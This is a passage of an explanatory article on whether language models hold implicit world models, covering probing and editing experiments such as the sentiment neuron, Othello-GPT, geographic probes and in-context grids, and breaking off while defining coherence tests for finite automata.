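# Implicit world models in large language models: why they are hard to observe and change, and the case for externalising them

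## What does it mean for a language model to contain a model of the world?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. That text describes things such as cities, board games, illnesses and quarrels between friends. A world model is a representation of the state of some part of the world. In a stronger sense of the term, it also represents how that state changes. An implicit world model is one that training has formed inside a network without anyone writing it down. An explicit world model sits outside the network in a form that people can read and edit, such as a graph, a table or a program. Externalising means producing an explicit world model from a language model.

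A network with a wrong or patchy representation of a street plan may give wrong directions, and correcting the directions one at a time would leave the cause in place. Researchers have disputed for years whether networks trained on text have such representations at all, and part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, observes that the term has no agreed definition and quotes three that differ. In October 2026, Zhu still called its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

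### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, handles "metaphysics" as the three tokens "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the network again. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. For a text that consists only of the word "metaphysics", and with the upright bar read as "given", the product is

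$$P(\text{met})\times P(\text{aph}\mid\text{met})\times P(\text{ysics}\mid\text{met, aph})$$

The network's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a stretch of real text, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Training ends after trillions of tokens, and the weights then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they vary with the input. To produce a lasting fact that the input doesn't supply, such as which city is the capital of France, the network must have stored it in the weights, while a fact that holds only in the current story can appear only in the activations.

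Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design made of stacked layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then runs through all the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Engineers call this running vector the residual stream, and they say that layers "read from" it and "write to" it. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from the inside, gives the update at layer $l$ as

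$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{ffn}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The attention block brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector halfway up the stack is the sum of the original token vector and the contributions of the layers below. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the residual stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions. If a network computes the state of a chessboard at one layer and uses it at a later one, the information has to pass through these vectors, so researchers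 look for it there.

No part of this machinery is designed to represent chessboards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how networks learn, but not what they learn.

### Why predicting text might require a state

The lecture *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) uses an old example from story understanding. Janet and Penny go to a shop to buy presents for Jack. Janet says she will buy him a top, and Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has one. In 2020, GPT-3 continued this story by having Penny say that Jack will get a top and Janet say that she will get him one. The continuation is grammatical, stays on topic and has the right person speak next, but it makes no sense after what Penny has just said. Later models no longer fail on this story, but the failure shows that following a story takes more than fluency.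 A reader also has to keep track of the situation, including the fact that Jack owns a top. Linguists sometimes draw such a situation as a small graph of objects and relations, and treat each new sentence as an update to it. After "she gave it to him", the updated graph shows him as the owner, although no sentence says that he owns the object.

The general argument starts with a writer describing a situation they have in mind, which develops according to rules that have nothing to do with grammar. The most dependable way to predict the writer's sentences would be to infer the situation from the text so far, work out what could happen next, and predict a description of that. Because training rewards good prediction, it might produce a network that does something like this.

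Training does not necessarily produce a world model, because it rewards anything that lowers the prediction error. That includes heuristics, which are shortcut rules that give the right answer on many inputs without representing the underlying state. Mitchell recalls a network that researchers trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. The network had picked up that lesions photographed with a ruler were more often malignant, a rule that worked on the data it came from but had nothing to do with skin.

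### Map, simulator, module

For Andreas, whether a network's representation of a situation counts as a model is a matter of degree. Models of the solar system serve as the illustration. A printed map shows how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, and can be used to answer many other questions that nobody wrote down in advance, but it cannot show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can show that and the date of the next eclipse. It cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because the actual orbits are built into its gears. That requires a physical simulation that computes the orbits from the forces.

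In the weaker sense, a world model is a map that represents the current state. In the stronger sense, it is a simulator that also represents how the state changes, whether on its own or because somebody acts. A network might correctly track who owns the top throughout a story and still fail to predict what would happen if Jack lost it. Zhu points out that ordinary text contains material for learning the stronger kind, since it is full of actions followed by their results, but that training on it does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long periods. In August 2024, Andreas placed the language models of the day somewhere between the map and the orrery when they generate text normally, and a little higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps.

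Engineers who build robots and game-playing agents often use "world model" in another sense, to mean a module that they design into a system. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the module's usual parts. An encoder compresses sensor data into a compact state. A recurrent component carries forward information about earlier events, including the actions taken. A dynamics component predicts the next compact state, and a decoder turns compact states back into observations. An agent can use the module to try out actions before taking them in reality. World Labs, a company that builds systems for generating three-dimensional scenes, sorts products of this kind into renderers, simulators and planners in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026).

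Oh calls such modules explicit world models because the dynamics component is separate from the rest of the system. They are explicit only in the sense that their designers know where they are and what they are for. Their knowledge is still stored in learned weights, which nobody can read as they would a graph or a program. A language model has no module labelled as a world model, so researchers have to search for whatever world model it has.

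### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a criterion that experimenters can use to test whether a network has learned a world model. The criterion covers only the map sense of the term, and they leave actions and their results to future work.

Their standard example is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processes text one character at a time, updating a fixed set of 4,096 numbers, called units, at each step. The training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable, yet one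 unit turned out to be high after favourable text and low after unfavourable text. On a standard collection of film reviews, a threshold on this one unit sorted favourable from unfavourable with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

The definition treats the network as a function $f$ from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$. The inputs come from a world $W$ through an observation process $\alpha$. We split the network at a chosen point, so that $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, where $f_1$ computes activations $Z$ from the input and $f_2$ computes the output from $Z$. We then look for a function $g$ that maps $Z$ to a simplified state $M$ of the world.

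| Symbol | General meaning | In the sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | the world | reviewers and their feelings |
| $\alpha$ | how the world gives rise to data | people write reviews, others collect them |
| $X$ | input | the text of a review so far |
| $Z$ | activations at the cut | the values of the 4,096 units |
| $Y$ | output | the next character |
| $M$ | simplified state of the world | the writer's sentiment |
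| $g$ | function from $Z$ to $M$ | taking the value of one unit |
| $\varphi_1$ | function from $W$ to $M$ | a person judging the sentiment |

There are now two routes from the world to $M$. In the direct route, $\varphi_1$, a person judges how the reviewer felt. In the other, the review becomes text, the network turns the text into activations, and $g$ computes one number from them. The activations contain the world model $M$ if both routes give the same result, that is, if $\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$. Real networks never achieve exact equality, and Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. How close it must be depends on the case.

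The definition must also require $g$ and $\varphi_1$ to be simple, because otherwise it would be trivial to satisfy. If $g$ could be any function, it might itself be a large network that works out the sentiment from traces of the original wording in $Z$, and its success would show only that $f_1$ had not destroyed the information. If $\varphi_1$ could be any function, we could call any pattern in the activations a model of something. For $g$, experimenters usually allow only linear functions, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. A small classifier of this kind, trained to predict a property of the world from activations, is called a probe. For $\varphi_1$, the working standard is often that a person can understand and apply it, which is vague.

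The name we give $M$ is also a hypothesis. Li and colleagues speak of the writer's state of mind, while Radford and colleagues describe the unit more narrowly, as a running estimate of the text's local sentiment. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) added one favourable word to the end of short test texts and fed the network's final state to a sentiment classifier. The classifier's accuracy on one collection of film-review sentences fell from about 92% to 52%. They ran this test on all the units together, but it suggests that the network's final state mostly reflected the tone of the last few words.

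In a transformer, the natural choice for $Z$ is the set of residual-stream vectors at all positions after some layer. But a single cut is a simplification. Li and colleagues compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which many layers gradually build a world model while others are already using it. One layer may therefore be enough to read the world model, but changing it can require edits at several layers, as it did in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on Othello moves.

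### Four further conditions

Even with simple functions, some cases that fit the definition are uninteresting. Li and colleagues add conditions to sort them out.

A world model is *learned* if no function as simple as $g$ could get $M$ directly from the input. Since $g$ takes the value of one unit, the comparable function on the input would look at one character. The sentiment neuron easily meets this condition, because no single character reveals the tone of a review. The margin is smaller if the function can use more of the input. A classifier that weighed words and phrases of up to three words had scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, less than half a percentage point below the neuron, although it needed labelled reviews to learn from. Whether a world model counts as learned therefore depends on which functions we call simple. To address this, Li and colleagues suggest replacing $f_1$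 with a random function and checking whether an equally simple $g$ still recovers $M$. The condition also matters for geography, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of places. Finding a map of the world's cities in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the network learned it in this sense.

It is *emergent* if no simple function could get $M$ from the output either. If Radford and colleagues had trained their network to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, a unit for sentiment would have been no surprise, because the task would have required one. But their network's output was the next character, which is not enough to determine the sentiment. "Emergent" is also commonly used to describe abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a separate meaning.

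A world model is *causal* if the rest of the computation depends on it. A network could represent the world perfectly in one half of its activations and compute its output entirely from the other half. A probe would find the representation, but the representation would not explain the output. Researchers can test for dependence with an intervention, in which they deliberately change one part of the system to see what else changes. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while their network generated reviews. The reviews were favourable at 1 and mostly unfavourable at −1, though some of those generated at −1 still contained favourable sentences. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), called the unit a dial. In the notation of the definition, let $h$ be a person's judgement of the tone $A$ of the generated text. Then some function $\varphi_2$ from $M$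 to $A$ should give the same answer as that judgement: $h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$. A world model is *causally complete* if it meets the stricter condition that $M$ fixes the entire output. The sentiment neuron is far from complete, since knowing that a review is favourable does little to determine its next letter. Li and colleagues expect completeness only in small artificial tasks such as modular arithmetic.

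Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the features given to a classifier and retrained the classifier. On the longer film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77%. It also fell by less than one percentage point on two of the three collections of short texts, and rose slightly on the third. They then trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units each, and most of these outperformed the sentiment neuron on its own. These results count against Radford and colleagues' suggestion that almost everything the network retains about sentiment sits in a single number. They don't show whether the network uses the neuron when it writes, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs and left the network unchanged. But they do show that a unit can track a property of the world, and steer the output, without being the only place where the network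 represents that property. Changing one part of a network may therefore not be enough to correct its world model, since other parts may represent the same property.

Finally, a world model is *local* if it works only for some part of the world. The network containing the sentiment neuron was trained on product reviews. On a large set of Yelp reviews, which are about businesses, its features did well with about ten labelled examples, but thousands of times as many added only slightly more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's training on product reviews, which have little to do with hospitality, location or atmosphere. OpenAI added that the network did worse the less a text resembled a review. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose language models. If they are right, asking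 whether a system has a world model is too coarse, and one should ask about a particular subject and range of inputs.

### Perfect answers without a model

A program could give the correct board position after any sequence of tic-tac-toe moves by looking the sequence up in a table. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, and their conditions exclude it. Before the program fetches the board, its only intermediate value is the number of the matching row. That number merely identifies the sequence of moves, so a function $g$ that turned row numbers into boards would have to contain the whole table and would not be simple. If "simple" were defined loosely enough to include $g$, the same kind of function would work directly on the moves, and the model would not be learned. Taking $Z$ to be the fetched board instead would make it the output itself,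 so the model would not be emergent.

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a larger version of this case, a machine that can respond sensibly in any conversation because a huge team has stored a good reply to everything anyone might say to it. Millière and Buckner report that most philosophers deny this machine would be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

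Other definitions look only at behaviour. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street grid. On their definition, a model recovers such a world if, after any valid sequence, the continuations it can generate are exactly those the rules allow. They prove that this is equivalent to always getting the set of allowed next tokens right. The definition ignores activations, so a table listing the legal moves after every possible sequence would pass. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also argues from behaviour, in this case to a world model in the simulator sense. It proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment,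 and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. "Contain" has a weaker meaning here than it does for Li and colleagues, because the proof shows that the information can be recovered from the agent's choices, but not where in the network it sits, or that it sits in any one place.

Behavioural definitions apply to any system whose outputs one can see, including commercial models whose weights are secret. Vafa and colleagues used theirs to build tests that expose incoherence which probes had missed. But behaviour alone is not enough to trace an error to its source. A table with one wrong entry and a network with a distorted map can give the same wrong answer to one question and make quite different errors on others. One can fix the table by correcting the entry, but correcting the network's map requires that the network contain a map on which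 its output depends. The definition of Li and colleagues at least makes this testable, though the result may not be clear-cut, because a network that satisfies the definition approximately may still produce many of its outputs by heuristics that bypass the world model.

Suppose that some of a language model's errors and biases come from an implicit world model, and that nobody can reliably read this world model from the network or change one part of it and observe the effects. Does the world model have to be written out explicitly before anyone can study it?

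## What is the evidence that such internal models exist?

Writing out a network's world model is only worthwhile if the network has one. The most thorough evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model comes from a small transformer trained on a board game, because the experimenters know the exact state of the game after every token. Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is harder to interpret because word statistics alone can produce some of the same results.

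### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out the legal moves therefore requires knowing the current colour of discs all over the board, and a disc can change colour many times after it is placed.

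In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on written records of Othello games. Each record is a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C4. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network has eight layers and uses vectors of 512 numbers. It starts from random weights, so at first it has no information about which squares are neighbours, that there are two colours or that discs flip. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million synthetic games in which a program picked legal moves at random. Both had to predict the next move, whether or not it was a good one.

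After training on the synthetic games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% before any training. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another network without any game that opens at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%.

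The team then trained a probe for each square to tell from the activations after a given layer whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, did much better. Their error rate on the synthetic version fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. On the random network it stayed near 26%, so these probes could not simply work out the board from traces of the moves.

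The predictions might still have ignored this board, so the team edited it. They took a position, chose one square and decided what it should contain instead. They then adjusted the activations $x$ at the latest move in small steps until the probe reported the altered board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The network's weights do not change. A single edit would not be enough, because the next layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text, where the activations still encode the old board. The team therefore started at the fourth layer and repeated the edit after every later one.

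If the altered board allowed, say, eight legal moves, the team took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal ones included plus the legal ones left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No legal game can reach the altered boards in this second set, so it is hard to argue that the edit merely made the activations resemble those of some other familiar sequence.

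Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, compares the network to a crow that has overheard many games through a window and calls out legal moves. Somebody finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current board, and moves a few seeds. The crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The same edits can help explain individual predictions. The team altered the represented squares one at a time and recorded how much the probability of a predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned some of the players' strategy.

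### The board as "mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes left the evidence open to doubt, because a more powerful probe may compute part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty.

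The rules are the same for both players, so a network that codes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, can use one procedure on every turn. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whether the move number is odd or even and reversing the answer accordingly, which a weighted sum cannot do. The network had encoded the board in a simple form, but the first team had looked for the colour of each disc instead of whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was.

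Linear probes also made editing easier. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the stepwise method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" vector, which reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02. Late in the game, however, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board, which suggests that it also uses heuristics.

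The result holds across several network designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral and Llama-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

### Beakers, chests and keys

Before the Othello work, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of the state of the world in models trained on ordinary text. They used BART and T5, in which an encoder transformer turns a text into vectors and a decoder transformer writes the continuation. They trained both models further on two kinds of text. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld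 consists of transcripts of text adventures with rooms, chests and keys. If a chest contains only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is empty, although the text doesn't state this.

A linear probe classified statements such as "the chest is empty" as true, false or undetermined, using the encoder's vectors. With T5, it got every fact right for 75.5% of the beakers and 96.9% of the TextWorld objects. Simple baselines also scored high. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start of the text gave 62.7% and 74.1%, and always guessing an object's most common final state gave 81.8% in TextWorld. The probe's advantage was clearer when every object in a situation had to be right. It achieved this for 14.3% of Alchemy texts and 53.8% of TextWorld texts, compared with 0.4% and 11.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the ability came from the models' original training on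 general text, since T5 scored nearly as well per object without the extra training.

To test whether the decoder relies on these states, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts about the same beakers. One text ends with the first beaker being drained, the other with the second being drained. They encoded both texts, then replaced the vectors describing the second beaker in the first text with the corresponding vectors from the second text. The decoder now had vectors for a situation that neither text describes, in which both beakers are empty. The share of T5's continuations that made sense in that situation rose from 37.9% to 75.4%, and BART's rose from 20.4% to 57.7%. Researchers now use the term "activation patching" for this kind of replacement.

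The experiment is less precise than the edits to the Othello board because it replaces everything the vectors at those positions encode. That may include the fact that somebody has just drained the beaker as well as the fact that it is empty. The experiment also used only Alchemy, in a version with artificially generated text.

### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the vectors for some of the places, and tested the probes on the rest. They did the same for the death years of 37,539 historical figures, and for four more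 collections of places, artworks and news headlines.

They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Probes scored higher on larger models, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

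A probe could score highly even if the network had no map. The network might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe, which learns from true coordinates, could then assign each country its position. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to the true location than that place's own prediction, which would average 0.5 by chance. On the largest model, the average rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, since the network might represent larger regions too.

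They also tested, on a small scale, whether the model uses this information. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2, they found a neuron (one unit of a feed-forward block) whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. When they set another neuron to zero, the model's predictions worsened most in sentences such as one calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. These neurons clearly affect what the model writes about dates and places, but the tests do not show that the model uses the full map that the probes recovered.

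### How much of the map is in the words?

Word counts already contain a rough map because nearby places share languages, climates and institutions, and so tend to appear with the same words. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found only limited geographic information in earlier and smaller language models, and suggested that it could come from which words occur together.

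One can test this with a control that runs the same probe on static word vectors for the same names instead of on activations. A static vector is a list of numbers that summarises which words occur near a given word. It is the same in every sentence, so it cannot reflect any processing of the text at hand. The probe would have to do better on a language model's activations than on static vectors, and in a way that points to a map, for example by ordering places correctly within a country.

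*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran this control on the places and people from Gurnee and Tegmark's study. The simplest static vectors average the vectors of the words in a name. A stronger kind has one vector for each Wikipedia article, so places with the same name get different vectors. The table compares them on the same test items.

| Input to the probe | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries | $R^2$, year of death |
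|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors, words averaged (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Static vectors, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 |

The static vectors account for much of the original result. Those for Wikipedia articles predict years of death about as well as Llama-2 does. Barenholtz also looked at which words the signal in averaged word vectors comes from. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue". Together these words sort places into rough regions, though none of them gives a coordinate. A rough location can score well, since guessing the average position of the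 right country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96.

In geography, Llama-2 still has a median error less than a third of that of the best static vectors, even though those vectors come from Wikipedia, as the test data does, and start with the correct place already identified. Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2's activations that linearly encodes country. A new probe could still order places within their countries, with correlations of about 0.55 in latitude and 0.53 in longitude, and static vectors explained only part of this. But when Barenholtz left out whole continents, a harder test than leaving out one country, no representation gave useful coordinates. The network seems to have more detailed geographic information than word counts provide, but the probes do not establish that it has a coherent map of the globe. The comparison with static vectors does not affect the tests on single neurons,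 because static vectors produce no text on which to test an intervention.

### Worlds that exist only in the prompt

Experimenters can avoid the statistics of the training text by inventing a world in the prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. A program took a random walk across the grid and listed the words it passed. They gave this list to Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, without mentioning a grid.

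As the list grew longer, the vectors for the words rearranged themselves into the shape of the grid. To measure this, the researchers averaged each word's recent vectors into one vector $h_i$ and computed what they call the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions began to improve quickly. Copying neighbours from earlier in the list could not explain the pattern of improvement. When the researchers used days of the week in a shuffled order, the new order also appeared in the vectors, but the usual order remained the stronger pattern.

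A low energy does not prove that the model has inferred a grid. Neighbours on the grid are also neighbours in the list, so an attention block that mixed each word's vector with the one before it would also bring neighbours' vectors closer together. It therefore matters whether the model can use the grid for anything besides continuing the list.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family plus OLMo 2. The models usually named a valid next word when continuing the list directly. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although their vectors reflected the grid just as well. In a harder task, the prompt gave pairs of words two steps apart on the grid and asked for the partner of a new word. Accuracy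 on the four-by-four grid was about 40%. When the prompt also stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the grid representations largely "inert", meaning that researchers can read them from the activations but the model does not use them for the task.

They also tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but all failed on grids. When the experimenters gave two Gemini models written coordinates, both solved the task almost perfectly. An explicit map helped where the implicit one did not, but they supplied the correct map rather than extracting it from the model.

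Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found a way to get models to make more use of these representations in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026). They named the squares after fruit and put up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own random walk, word pairs and answer, with the fruit in different places, so none revealed the arrangement in the question. The examples raised accuracy in nine models from seven families.

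A linear probe could tell which fruits were neighbours on the grid about equally well with no examples in the prompt and with 32. But the examples changed which directions in the activations represented the grid, so probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them.

Matsutani and colleagues tested for use by erasing the grid. They took the directions that the probe relied on and removed the differences between fruits along them:

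$$h \leftarrow h - \Pi\,(h - \bar{h})$$

In this formula, $h$ is a fruit's vector, $\bar{h}$ is the average over all the fruits, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part along the probe's directions. They then trained a new probe on what was left and erased again, up to 20 times, in case the network encoded the grid in several places. For comparison, they made equally large changes along random directions. Erasing the grid lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the random changes did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples.

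The examples therefore seem to make the model rely more on the grid. This reliance does not account for the whole improvement, since examples can also teach shortcuts such as ruling out some answers. A comparison with random directions also does not show whether erasing other task-relevant information would have reduced performance as much.

### Predicting what happens next

Most of these experiments concern world models in the weaker sense, a representation of the current state. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger sense by using language models as simulators. Given the history of a text environment and an agent's next action, the model writes the environment's response. They trained two small open models on records of an agent acting in five environments.

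On household tasks in ALFWorld and science experiments in SciWorld, both models predicted the exact response at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the larger models given only three examples, reached 77% in ALFWorld and 73% in SciWorld. Scores were lower in the harder environments, at about 71% in TextWorld, 78% in a simulated web shop and 49% in a collection of software tools.

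Small errors could build up over many steps, so Li and colleagues also let agents carry out whole tasks inside one of the trained simulators, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the repeated actions succeeded on average 96% as often as actions that agents chose in the real environment. In the web shop, the average was only 67%. The results show that a language model can learn to behave like a simulator, but not what inside the network makes this possible, because the researchers measured only its outputs.

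### When should a network learn a world model?

Othello is a favourable case because the board and whose turn it is fully determine the legal moves. The Gradient calls the board a "sufficient statistic", a summary that keeps everything needed for the prediction. Nobody can write down a comparable summary for ordinary text. There are too many possible Othello games to memorise, so tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves, although this does not prove that training must find it.

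*General agents contain world models* proves that agents have world models, but only if they succeed at a sufficiently varied set of goals. A model that can continue a random walk but fails at a simple task on the same grid does not meet that condition. Park and colleagues prove a narrower result, that vectors which minimise the Dirichlet energy show the shape of the underlying graph. This explains why a grid becomes visible once the energy is low, but not why training on text produces a network that lowers it.

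### Readable from the activations, and shown to be used

The evidence that language models use their internal world models is strongest for the smallest and most artificial worlds, but still thin for what they learn about places and people from ordinary text.

| World | Readable from the activations? | Shown to be used? |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Yes, almost perfectly and with a linear probe | Yes. Editing a square changes the predicted moves to fit the new board |
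| Beakers and text adventures | Partly. Single objects are often right, complete situations much less often | Yes for beakers, through a coarse replacement of vectors. Not tested for text adventures |
| Places and dates | Yes, but static word vectors account for much of it | Only for a few single neurons |
| Grids defined in the prompt | Yes | Little without solved examples, and partly with them |
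| Responses of text environments | Not tested | Not tested. The models' outputs are accurate in simple environments |

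## How accurate and coherent are these internal models?

A probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations almost perfectly, but because it checks one position at a time, it does not show whether the network treats two games alike when they have led to the same board. This matters for correcting a network's world model, because a correction helps only if the network relies on the same representation of a state however it got there. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues built tests of this kind of coherence that need only a network's outputs. Several networks with near-perfect accuracy on single predictions failed these tests.

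### A corridor with four positions

The tests are for worlds that work as finite automata. A finite automaton has a finite number of states and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or marks the token as invalid. For example, suppose a robot starts at the left end of a corridor with four positions and a wall at each end. The token L moves it one position to the left, and R moves it one to the right.

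| Position | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | invalid | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | invalid |

Positions 2 and 3 have the same valid next tokens, so a network that mixed them up could still predict a valid next move from either. The mistake would show only later, since RR is valid from position 2 but runs into the wall from position 3. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states there is some sequence that is valid from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long.

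Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. A program with no model of the world can therefore be nearly perfect at next-token prediction, although it cannot be perfect.

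### Compression and distinction

The tests therefore compare whole continuations. For a state $q$, let $C(q)$ be the set of continuations that the rules allow. For a token sequence $s$, let $\hat C(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network accepts after $s$, meaning that it gives each of their tokens a probability above some threshold, usually 1%. The boundary $B(q_1,q_2)$ contains the sequences that are valid from $q_1$ but become invalid from $q_2$ only at the last token. The network's boundary $\hat B(s_1,s_2)$ contains the sequences that it accepts after $s_1$ but rejects after $s_2$ only at the last token.

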